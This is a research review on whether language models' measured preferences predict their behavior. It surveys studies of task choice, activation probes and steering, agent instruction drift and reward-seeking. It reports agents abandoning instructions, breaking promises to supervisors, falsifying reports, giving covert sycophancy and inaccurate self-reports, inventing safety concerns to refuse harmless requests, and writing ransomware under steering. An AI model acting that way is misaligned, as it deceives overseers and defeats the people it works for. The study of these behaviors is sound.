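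So there is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that, for the outcomes tested, promising a model an outcome it ranks higher doesn't noticeably improve its writing. In the forum post, the researchers add that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore "likely not a safety concern". That doesn't follow, because a preference can cause harm without making a model work harder. A model that favors one charity over another can steer donations through its advice, and Slama and colleagues found that models' rankings predict such advice almost perfectly.

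## Do models pick and pursue the tasks they say they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied its promised outcome. A model could be indifferent to such promises and still prefer some kinds of work, such as discussing philosophy, to others, such as sorting a list. Preferences between kinds of work are easier to test, because researchers can offer both tasks and see which one the model takes up.

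### Letters in four rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they wanted to talk about and then gave them the chance to do so. They asked each model three open questions 100 times, such as what it would most like to talk about or work on if it could choose anything. Another model identified the recurring topics. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly named consciousness and understanding. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 named AI most often in response to one wording of the question, but its answers to a similar wording were split almost evenly among creativity, language and AI.

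In new sessions, each model then moved through a virtual building by choosing actions from a list. The building had four rooms, each with 20 letters from imaginary users. The letters in one room were about the model's favorite topics. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive chores such as listing facts, and criticism that belittled the model. The rooms swapped themes between sessions, and the model saw previews of all the letters before it decided where to go. It had to answer every letter it opened.

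Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. One condition had no prices, and in the other two, prices took effect after the fourth letter. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the room with its favorite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, the model earned 2 coins for entering the room with its favorite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 20 for criticism. The table shows the average share of the letters each model read that came from its favorite topics. An even split between the rooms would give 25%.

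| Model | No prices | Favorite room costs most | Favorite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When there were no prices, the two Claude 4 models did what they had said they preferred to do. In all ten sessions, Sonnet 4 read more letters about its favorite topics than about anything else, and Opus 4 did so in eight. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference, which fits its less settled answers to the open questions.

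This test is fairly easy to pass, because the only alternatives to the favorite topics were coding, chores and insults. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also named mostly the same topics, so one model's statements might have predicted the other's choices as well as its own.

The models' comments on the critical letters predicted their behavior less well. Opus 4 expressed discomfort with the letters and could have stayed out of the room that held them, but in the sessions without prices it read about as many letters as it did coding problems or chores. It also wrote that the criticism gave it valuable insight, so reading the letters doesn't clearly contradict what it said.

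### What the prices did

Rewards changed behavior more than costs did. When the critical letters paid best, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 of them per session and 2.5 letters on its favorite topics. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time walking in and out of the best-paying room without reading anything, and collected 1,150 coins on average. The rewards probably had a larger effect than the table suggests, because they started only after the first four of roughly ten to twelve letters in each session.

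Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 still preferred its favorite topics in the reward condition. It read an average of 3.6 letters on those topics and 3.3 critical letters, but the individual sessions are less clear. Opus 4 read more letters on its favorite topics in four sessions, more critical letters in five, and equal numbers in one.

Tagliabue and Dung also argue that choosing the favorite room about a quarter of the time is impressive when it costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. This argument depends on the coins having value to the models, but the models had no other use for them, and a single payment let them read as many letters in a room as they liked. In 26 of the 28 cost sessions with a recorded final balance, the model ended with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so the price usually didn't force it to give up anything. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never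 told the models what the coins were worth and that it might have been better to charge for reading.

The topics the models said they preferred predicted what two of the three did when nothing else was at stake, but coins with no stated use weakened or reversed the pattern. The strength of the preferences is hard to judge, because a model that collects coins may have only weak preferences about the letters, or it may treat any score as something to maximize.

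The same study found that other self-reports can be much less stable. The models completed a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 normally and 204 when the prompt asked it to format its answer as code. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge an unrelated dialogue. A test that used these scores to predict behavior could give a different result if only the format changed.

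### Twenty models choose their work

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies using consequential choices, in which the model names a task and then has to start on it. In their first experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

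A model might choose the shorter version of everything to save effort. To separate this from a dislike of tedium, the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required equally long answers. They fitted a curve for each model and kind of task:

P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₂T)))

T is the average length of the shorter answer, including any reasoning, and a and b are fitted numbers. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths the model typically produced, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. A positive difference means the model avoids longer answers more strongly when the task is tedious.

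Most models showed such a difference. Among the models that always reason, the more capable ones showed a larger difference because they chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. Among the nine models that didn't reason, the trend was weaker and could be due to chance (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

A model that tries to avoid errors would produce the same pattern as one that is averse to tedium. The tedious tasks have correct answers, and the prompt told the models not to show any working. A list of 160 temperatures gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a list of 80, whereas an 80th crossword clue can't be wrong in the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using tedious tasks that the model always gets right.

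In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 of their own, described below. Among the Quora questions, models preferred those that asked them to explain a concept or fix a problem, and tended to avoid those that asked for ethical judgments or recommendations. The models' category rankings agreed closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

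A further analysis of 514 questions estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. They would prefer such a question to an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time (a difference of 310 Elo points). They tended to prefer questions from people who sounded distressed, so they weren't avoiding emotional questions in general.

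Wang and colleagues call this avoidance "covert sycophancy", a way of pleasing users by withholding what they don't want to hear. But a model that prefers to avoid these questions may still answer them honestly when asked. To show that the avoidance predicts sycophancy, researchers would have to ask the models these questions one at a time and check whether the models with the strongest aversion give the most flattering answers.

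The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work, and to avoid real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with each other less about these tasks than they had about questions, with a median correlation of 0.53 between their rankings of the nine sectors.

For some models, the order of the two tasks mattered more than their content. Llama 3.3 70B favored the first task by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1. The fitted rankings correct for this, so they describe what a model would tend to choose if order had no effect. That is the right way to measure a preference for a kind of work, but task order would predict Llama's next choice better than the rankings would. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position effects on average.

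### From free writing to chosen questions

Having a model choose a task and then do it doesn't by itself test predictive validity, because there is no separate behavior to predict. The 20 added questions come closest to providing a separate behavior. Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they wanted, then gave some of the essays to Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote a casual question that each essay might have answered. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what was so special about fungi. The models then chose between these questions and the real ones from Quora.

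Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to every category of real question, often by hundreds of Elo points. Models' writing on subjects they chose themselves therefore predicts which questions they pick in another conversation. This is better evidence than accuracy in predicting held-out choices, because writing an essay and choosing between two questions are different behaviors.

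But all 20 models saw the same 20 questions, whichever model had written the original essays. So the result shows that models as a group prefer the sort of thing they tend to write. To test whether an individual model's essays predict its own choices, researchers could offer it questions based on its essays alongside questions based on other models' essays. This may be difficult because the essays were so alike. Of the 400 essays, 336 (84%) were automatically labeled "contemplative", and only 19 received the next most common label, "whimsical". Memory and attention were the most common themes.

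The added questions also differed from the real ones in ways unrelated to free writing. A language model wrote them, and many were probably safe, abstract and open-ended. Real human questions on the same themes would have made a better comparison. Wang and colleagues call the added questions "leisure" questions, but the prompt for the essays didn't mention leisure. A model could write a thoughtful essay because it has learned that good writing is thoughtful, then choose similar questions because it expects to answer them well.

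When the models had tools, they no longer all did the same thing. The researchers told each model that it had some free time and gave it a command line and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical pictures, such as Mandelbrot sets. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models struggled with the tools and quit early.

Someone who had read only the essays would have expected the models to spend their free time reflecting on memory and silence. The prompts also differed, since one said to write about anything and the other offered free time to do anything, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Still, both prompts left the choice to the model, and what it chose depended heavily on what it was able to do.

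### Is doing the task a real cost?

Wang and colleagues argue that the choices in their experiment have real consequences even for a model that suspects it is being tested, because it must still do the work it picks. But nobody has shown that writing another 80 Roman numerals leaves a model worse off, and the experiment didn't limit the model's output in a way that would force it to save effort for something else.

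The tedium results are the best evidence that having to do the work affects which tasks models choose, because models responded to both the length and the type of work. But a model could make the same choices by predicting what a person would find boring. Its choices would then match its description of itself, but having to do the work would have no effect on them.

The 300-token limit on the occupational tasks shouldn't have affected the choices, since the models weren't told about it. The prompt's conflicting instructions are a bigger problem. According to the prompt, the model would receive reference files "at the time of completion" and should focus on the description for now, but the prompt then instructed it to begin work. A model could reasonably infer that it wouldn't have to finish a task without the files it needed.

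The limit also means the experiment can't show how well a model pursues the work it prefers. A model might choose a legal task over a real estate task and do both equally well, or choose the legal task and abandon it halfway. To find out, researchers would have to assign both tasks to the same model and compare the results.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic also measures task preferences and reports them in its system cards, the long reports it publishes on new models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. The best predictors of the tested models' choices were a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Mythos Preview's choices were more closely linked to difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it was the first to show a significant preference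 for tasks that required more autonomy.

Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks, but Mythos Preview tends to choose difficult ones. A preference measured in one Claude model can therefore be a poor guide to the preferences of a later one. Like the rankings of Wang and colleagues, these results describe which tasks a model picks. They don't show whether Mythos Preview does better work on those tasks.

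The latest system card may add little, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports few surprises in the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's earlier commentary, *Claude Opus 5*, says that the assessment of that model relied on metrics and answers to test questions, and that the model seemed to have become better at giving the right answers. If so, later models could appear to have more consistent preferences even if their answers don't predict their behavior any better.

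### Leaving a conversation

Researchers can also test preferences by giving a model the option to leave, which it can use during a single task without comparing two. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 had shown an aversion to harm in both its stated preferences and its behavior, which is some evidence that the two match for the worst requests.

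We can learn little about a model's weaker preferences from its use of the option to end a conversation. Anthropic intended the option only for rare cases, so a model that follows its instructions wouldn't end a conversation because the work was dull. A low rate of use therefore doesn't show that a model is content with its other tasks. Training to refuse harmful requests could explain both a model's stated aversion to them and its decision to leave.

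*Model Welfare* reports that Claude Mythos Preview has also said it wants this option, especially for harmful conversations. *Section 5* reports that in longer interviews, the model repeatedly objected that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, didn't have it. Researchers could test whether the model acts on this stated wish by adding the option to Claude Code and recording when the model uses it. For a fuller test, they could have the model rank a broad range of tasks by choosing between pairs, then assign it each task in a new conversation that it can leave without penalty. If the ranking predicts behavior, the model should leave low-ranked tasks more often, including harmless ones.

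### Reading preferences inside the model

So far, the evidence has come from what models write and do. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the preferences in a model's internal activity. As a model reads a task, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

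predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers chose the weights so that the formula matched the elicited utilities of 4,000 tasks. They then tested the formula on tasks outside that set.

The probe's predicted utilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. For a topic missing from the probe's training data, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A similar formula using another model's representation of the text did worse, so the probe picks up more than the subject of the task. But the probe only predicts more choices of the same kind.

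The probe is more informative when the model's preferences change and the tasks don't. With prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The researchers also had the models play an evil character, and compared the probe's scores for replies that fulfilled a harmful request with its scores for replies to a harmless version of that request. With Gemma in its usual role, the harmful replies scored 4.5 points lower on average, but in the evil role they scored 1.2 points higher. With Qwen, the gap shrank in the evil role but didn't reverse.

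A probe trained on the usual assistant could also predict some of the evil character's choices. Its predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's utilities, even though the two roles' utilities were slightly opposed, with a correlation of −0.15. This suggests that the roles share some internal mechanisms, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

### Changing the activity and watching the choice

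A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test whether Gemma uses the information their probe reads, Gilg and colleagues used steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They offered Gemma two tasks, then added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest settings they report, this changed the chance of Gemma choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

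The researchers chose which steering strengths to report after seeing the results, so the reported range may make steering look more effective than it is. This selection is unlikely to explain such a large effect, especially since steering also worked when Gemma played six different characters. Steering could even make the evil character choose a harmless task, so it doesn't simply make the model follow its role more closely.

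Steering also affected behavior that didn't involve choosing between tasks:

- On harmful requests, positive steering raised the share that Gemma fulfilled from 0% to 65%. Some replies contained working ransomware.
- On harmless requests, negative steering lowered the share that it fulfilled from 100% to 70%. Gemma sometimes invented safety concerns as a reason to refuse.
- In long documents that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition, positive steering of the relevant passage made Gemma less likely to point the problem out. Negative steering of the matching passage in harmless versions made it report problems that weren't there in 49% of replies. Steering a neutral passage instead reduced this to 2%.

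This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the refusals that Slama and colleagues found, because here the researchers changed something inside the model and the refusals changed with it. But the probe's weights may partly reflect how acceptable a request is, as well as how much Gemma prefers it, because the training tasks included harmful requests, which Gemma tends to rank low. Leaving out one of the main sets of harmful requests hardly changed the weights, although the training data still included harmful requests from other sources.

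Steering Gemma more strongly towards a high utility led it to turn down work as beneath it in some open-ended conversations, so the effect was not simply more cooperation. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, the larger of the two models, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. The causal evidence therefore covers only one mid-sized model, and a probe that predicts choices accurately may not give researchers a way to control them.

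The steering results show which task Gemma takes on, whether it complies with a request and what it points out to the user, but not whether it would do better work on a task after steering raised that task's utility. Repeating Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition with mild steering would test this without the model having to believe in a sponsor or a prize.

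## Do elicited preferences predict what agents do over many steps?

Taking on a task is only the first decision a model makes when it works as an agent, in a loop where it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A long task can involve dozens of such decisions, and they differ from the questions researchers use to measure preferences. The user doesn't list the options, so the agent has to notice that there is a choice. For example, a user who asks for a login page doesn't ask the agent to choose between security and convenience. A failed test or a comment in a file can change what the agent does next. The employer's instructions usually stay in the context throughout, so they can outweigh a preference at any step. Early choices also limit later ones, since an agent that has built half a program in one way will find it easier to continue that way.

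These differences could make a preference matter more or less. Suppose a slight preference leads an agent to break an instruction at 5% of steps. A single question would rarely reveal this, but if the steps are independent, the agent will break the instruction at least once in 46% of 12-step tasks and 92% of 50-step tasks. But even a strong preference has no effect if the choice never comes up. A model may also fail to act on what it knows. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can describe the turn-taking solution to a coordination game, or predict an opponent's next move, and still fail to adapt when they play.

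In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks with tools. They report very different value profiles in the two formats. Part of the difference may arise because the agent tasks deliberately leave the conflict implicit. The profiles also changed with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Measuring the model alone therefore leaves out part of what determines the agent's behavior.

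### Asking agents about their habits

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report their habits on everyday tasks that an agent can do well in several ways. When a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use, for instance, Claude asks about the device, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking.

Three of the researchers and three language models each read 408 complete task logs to find out which habits distinguish agents. They proposed 716 possible differences, which the team merged into 23 axes. Each axis has a few labels and a rule for choosing between them. For example, one axis is whether the agent asks the user questions before its first real answer, after it, both or never.

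Eighteen models then did 86 new tasks three times each, which produced 4,644 logs. They could search the web, run Python code and send questions to a simulated user. A language model read each log three times and chose a label for each axis each time, without being told which agent had produced the log. On a sample of 17 logs, its labels matched the majority of three human readers in 84% of cases.

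Fourteen of the models also answered a questionnaire with one multiple-choice question per axis. They answered each question ten times in separate conversations, with the options in different orders. The researchers told each model to report what it usually does, "not what an ideal assistant should do". This setup gave the self-reports a good chance of predicting behavior, because the questions described the same behaviors the researchers looked for in the logs.

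A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The rate ranged from 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But each model's answers matched the behavior of the *other* 13 models almost as often, on an average of 48.7% of axes. Most of the correct answers were therefore true of agents in general, much as Blandfort and Pawar found for misbehavior. Claude Opus 5 may be an exception, since its answers matched its own behavior on 56.5% of axes and that of other models on 31.8%. The difference is only about six axes out of 23, so a longer questionnaire would be worth trying.

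The table shows the three axes on which self-reports matched behavior best, then the three on which they matched worst. Overlap runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a model gave each answer exactly as often as it showed the corresponding behavior. All figures are averages over the 14 models, and the behavior column excludes logs to which the axis didn't apply.

| Habit | Most common self-report | Share of answers | Share of behavior | Overlap |
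|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using facts about the user | Tailors the answer to them | 100% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Emoji and ornaments | Uses none | 88% | 66% | 0.67 |
| Purpose of running code | Calculates results | 84% | 57% | 0.64 |
| Revising after criticism | Admits the mistake | 96% | 23% | 0.26 |
| Asking the user questions | Both before and after the first answer | 91% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Commenting between tool calls | Comments briefly | 61% | 27% | 0.20 |

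The best result, on whether models tailor their answers, is the least informative because nearly every model does so nearly all the time. Some of the errors make models look better than they are, such as the claim to admit mistakes, but not all do. In 68% of answers, models said that they apply the user's requirements inconsistently from one draft to the next, but they did so in only 27% of cases.

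Overlap averaged 0.48 across all axes, below the 0.58 that random answers would have scored. This comparison makes the models' answers look worse than they are, because the measure penalizes a model for always giving the same answer. Suppose an agent does A in 60% of tasks and B and C in 20% each. If it always reports A, the overlap is 0.6, but if it picks each answer a third of the time, the overlap is 0.73. Comparing the most common answer with the most common behavior is a fairer test of a questionnaire that asks what a model typically does.

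Erratic behavior doesn't explain the mismatches. When the researchers built a profile of each model from half of the tasks, the closest profile from the other half belonged to the same model 90% of the time. Some habits are also hard to change on request. When told to adopt its rarest behavior on each axis, Gemma 4 31B increased it from 3.6% to 23.0% on average. Heavy use of emoji rose from 17% to 98%, but detailed commentary between tool calls rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%. For habits as hard to change as commentary, even a sincere intention might poorly predict what the agent will do.

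### Coding agents that abandon their instructions

Whether an agent drops an instruction that conflicts with its values matters more for safety than whether it tends to ask questions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent worked through 12 requests in a small code base, under a standing instruction that favored one value over another. For one pair of values, the instruction was either to pass on raw user records so that analysts lost no information, or to anonymize them. The other two pairs were security against convenience (writing passwords into the code) and security against efficiency (skipping a login check). The researchers ran each version ten times without pressure and ten times with arguments against the instruction in the code comments.

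The agents mostly drifted in one direction, toward privacy and security. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often anonymized records against their instructions, but they almost never exposed records they were told to anonymize. By the ninth request in the efficiency version, GPT-5 mini was performing the forbidden login check in every run. But Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the efficiency instruction, and Grok drifted away from privacy when comments encouraged it.

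Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon instructions that oppose strongly held values. However, they infer each value's strength from the drift it is supposed to explain instead of measuring it separately, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which instructions the agents would abandon. Earlier measurements would have given conflicting predictions. Chiu and colleagues compared the rankings of two models, and both put privacy near the bottom when asked directly but first in dilemmas. If the newer GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 share those rankings, only the dilemmas would have correctly predicted the direction of their drift.

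GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction to pass on raw records when it was not under pressure, but it did so nearly every time when comments pressured it to. Some of those comments included claims of authority as well as arguments. According to the most severe one, auditors had flagged raw personal data and passing it on was forbidden with immediate effect. A conscientious employee who didn't care about privacy might also have stopped. An equally convincing comment in favor of exposing personal data is probably harder to write, so the drift may have been one-sided partly because the comments favoring privacy were stronger.

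Violations also tended to increase over the 12 requests, especially under pressure. The researchers shuffled the requests, so the later ones weren't harder. But by then the agent had read more comments and had often already broken the instruction, so it is impossible to tell how much time alone contributed. Showing all the comments at the first request would help separate their effect from that of time.

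### Forgetting and momentum

Agents can abandon a goal without preferring another one. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between an instruction that has disappeared from the agent's context and one that is still there but that the model no longer connects to the right object. A missing instruction can't explain the coding results, because the instruction stayed in the system prompt.

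Losing track of an instruction could even produce one-sided drift. An agent that does so will probably write ordinary code without passwords in it, which violates an instruction to include them but complies with an instruction to leave them out. To check for this, Saebo and colleagues had another model look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. It found them in GPT-5 mini's efficiency runs, so forgetting is unlikely there. It didn't confirm that the violations in the convenience runs without pressure were planned, so the agents may just have made mistakes in those runs.

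*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, came closer to testing a forecast. Agents managed a stock portfolio for 30 steps with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to reduce emissions. In a separate test without such pressure, the system prompt asked for profit and the user asked for lower emissions, and the researchers recorded which goal each agent followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt in this test and were generally among the most resistant to drift in the long simulations. But Qwen3-235B, which followed the system prompt next most often, drifted in several of the simulations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly sided with the user in the separate test but resisted drift better than Qwen did. The comparison is rough because it covers only eight models, and it concerns obedience to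 the system prompt, not a preference for profit or lower emissions.

The agent's history mattered more. Every newer model kept to the profit goal when it ran the portfolio from the start, but several drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues measure drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

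In some simulations, the agents put new money into the stocks their instructions called for but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. If the inherited stocks made up 80% of the budget, drift would be 0.8 even though every new purchase followed the instructions. A preference measured in a fresh conversation couldn't predict this, because the test wouldn't measure the agent's failure to undo earlier choices.

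A second environment also makes drift hard to explain by values alone. Agents managed the queue in an emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. As they worked, patients died and messages urged them to go by medical need. If asked, most of these models would presumably say that the sickest should go first, although nobody measured this. Yet most of the newer models largely kept to the insurance rule.

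Asking agents whether they will follow the rules doesn't help much to predict whether they will, either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), all three tested models expressed strong commitment in every run, then broke the rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models gave the same answer every time, their answers couldn't identify the runs in which they would break the rules. What a model writes while acting can also mislead. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls, and in 8.6% of them the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. For Llama 4 Scout, the share was half.

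### A learned pull towards the grader

Training may also give agents a goal that preference questions don't reveal. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. A model could learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

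Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by training false beliefs into copies of a model. Thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts taught one copy that the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a model given these claims in its prompt might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

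They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs that use double quotes, they calculate

gap = logit R(grader wants double, leadership single) − logit R(grader wants single, leadership double)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from early to late stages when the conflict involved the grader. It changed comparatively little in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

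They then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the model's beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The late-stage model also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

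Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the change, including that later stages had absorbed the invented documents better, and found none that adequately accounted for it. The method also usually gave the right answer for models they had trained to please a particular party, although a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't establish how strong reward-seeking is in released models, which also go through safety training.

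Reward-seeking could displace a preference that is real. Imagine that a model scores each option as

u + w × g

where u is its preference, g is the reward it expects from a grader, and w is how much it cares about that reward. If a preference question gives no hint of which answer a grader would favor, g is the same for both options and cancels out, leaving only u. Suppose honesty then leads by 1 unit, so that the model picks it 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry rule. In a coding task where tests pass only if the agent breaks its promise, the expected reward might favor dishonesty by 3 units. The model would now be honest only 12% of the time, although its preference hadn't changed.

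Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking depends on context. A model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat but think about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training. Expectations about graders may also affect its answers to preference questions. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An elicited preference could then be the model's guess about which answer scores well, and would predict behavior only where the model expects graders to reward the same thing. The study didn't fit utilities for the o3 stages, so the idea that reward-seeking displaces them is still a hypothesis.

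### Measuring utilities before a long task

Few studies seem to have fitted a model's utilities and then followed the same model through a long task. The closest is still the study by Slama and colleagues, who found no effect of preferences in their GAIA and Cybench runs but could easily have missed a small one.

Some evidence suggests that values supplied to an agent can shape its work over many steps. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave value statements to agents that repeatedly modify themselves. Opposing values, such as openness and conservation, led to significantly different scores, and agents given certain values wrote larger and more complex programs on all six tasks. Later versions inherit the code, so an agent's early choices can persist. But a value written into the instructions is much easier to act on than a default preference, as the results with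 personas in the economic games also suggested.

It therefore remains untested whether a ranking from pairwise choices can predict which instructions an agent will abandon or which design it will choose when the user leaves the decision open. We also don't know whether such predictions get worse as tasks get longer, or whether reward-seeking weakens them. Researchers could start with the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, fitting each model's utilities for outcomes such as "customer records stay anonymous" and "analysts get complete data" in separate conversations, then using them to predict violations across many pairs of values. Some pairs should have little to do with safety, such as readability against speed, so that ordinary secure coding habits alone can't produce the predicted pattern.

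## Does weak prediction mean a bad measure or a preference tied to its context?

If utilities failed to predict those violations, the result could mean several things. The same is true of the tests that researchers have already run, in which measured preferences predict a model's donation advice very well, its refusals fairly well and the quality of its work hardly at all. Suppose a model always ranks charity A above charity B but works equally hard for both. There are at least five possible explanations:

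- The ranking may only reflect answer habits, meaning the way the model handles preference questions. It should then predict answers to similar questions and little else.
- The model may have a context-bound preference, favoring A when it gives advice but not when it writes or codes. The ranking should then predict new behavior in advice-like situations, and fail in the same places every time.
- The model may favor A everywhere, but a stronger motive, such as helping the user, may override the preference. The ranking should then predict better when the instructions leave the model freer to choose.
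- The preference may give the model no reason to behave differently. Someone who loves a charity will judge a reading passage the same way whoever gets the prize. In that case, even a large change in the preference should make no difference.
- The behavior may also depend on beliefs and skill. A model that doubts the donation is real, or can't write any better, won't do more for A. Prediction should then improve once researchers account for what the model believes and can do.

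Several of these explanations can be true at once, and different tests may fail for different reasons. Random noise can also hide a real link between measured preferences and behavior, so it makes sense to check first how much of the weak prediction noise could explain.

### How much noise lowers a correlation

A measurement can't predict the part of a behavior that varies at random. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect on correlations in 1904. If the random errors in the two measurements are independent, the observed correlation can be at most

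√(reliability of the measure × reliability of the behavior)

Reliability here is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If the measures of preference and behavior each have a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them will be only 0.5, even if the underlying preference and behavior are perfectly correlated.

Kocielnik and colleagues didn't measure reliability in quite this way, but they report how consistent each model's self-reports were whether or not the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, and how consistent its behavior was. These consistencies can serve as rough estimates of reliability. For honesty they were 0.81 and 0.45, which puts a ceiling of about 0.60 on the correlation. The observed correlation across separate sessions was 0.53, so noise could account for most of its distance from 1. For the card game, the consistencies were 0.23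 and 0.41, which put the ceiling at about 0.31. The observed correlation was only 0.12, so noise explains part of the weakness but probably not all of it.

Sycophantic behavior had an average consistency of −0.02 across models, which on this reading leaves nothing stable to predict. But the consistency was −0.96 for Qwen3 235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and random noise doesn't produce correlations that strong. The questionnaire had reliably changed what these two models did, so their behavior without it may be perfectly repeatable. Running the task twice in fresh conversations, without the questionnaire either time, would test this.

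The ceilings are also rough because they come from averages over 11 models, while the formula applies to each model separately. Three models had honesty correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, far above the average ceiling. A correlation close to its ceiling isn't necessarily meaningful, either. For implicit bias, the ceiling is 0.71 and the observed correlation was −0.66, but that could be because the models produced the same stereotyped lists regardless of their stated intentions.

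Kocielnik and colleagues considered whether small random differences in how servers run a model could explain why links disappear between sessions. They point out that such differences would limit the correlation for every task, but some links survived.

The formula can also be used to work out a minimum reliability from an observed correlation. In the charity-style tests by Slama and colleagues, preference rankings correlated with donation advice at 0.98 in three models. No correlation can exceed the square root of either measure's reliability if the errors are independent, so the rankings in those models must then have had a reliability of at least 0.98², or about 0.96. Two of these models, D and E, showed no clear tendency to do better on the quiz for entities they preferred. Noise in the rankings can't be the reason, so either quiz accuracy was too noisy or it was barely related to preference.

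### Do the measures only capture answer habits?

Answer habits explain a good deal in character questionnaires, because models can usually tell which trait an item is about and tend to answer all the items about that trait alike.

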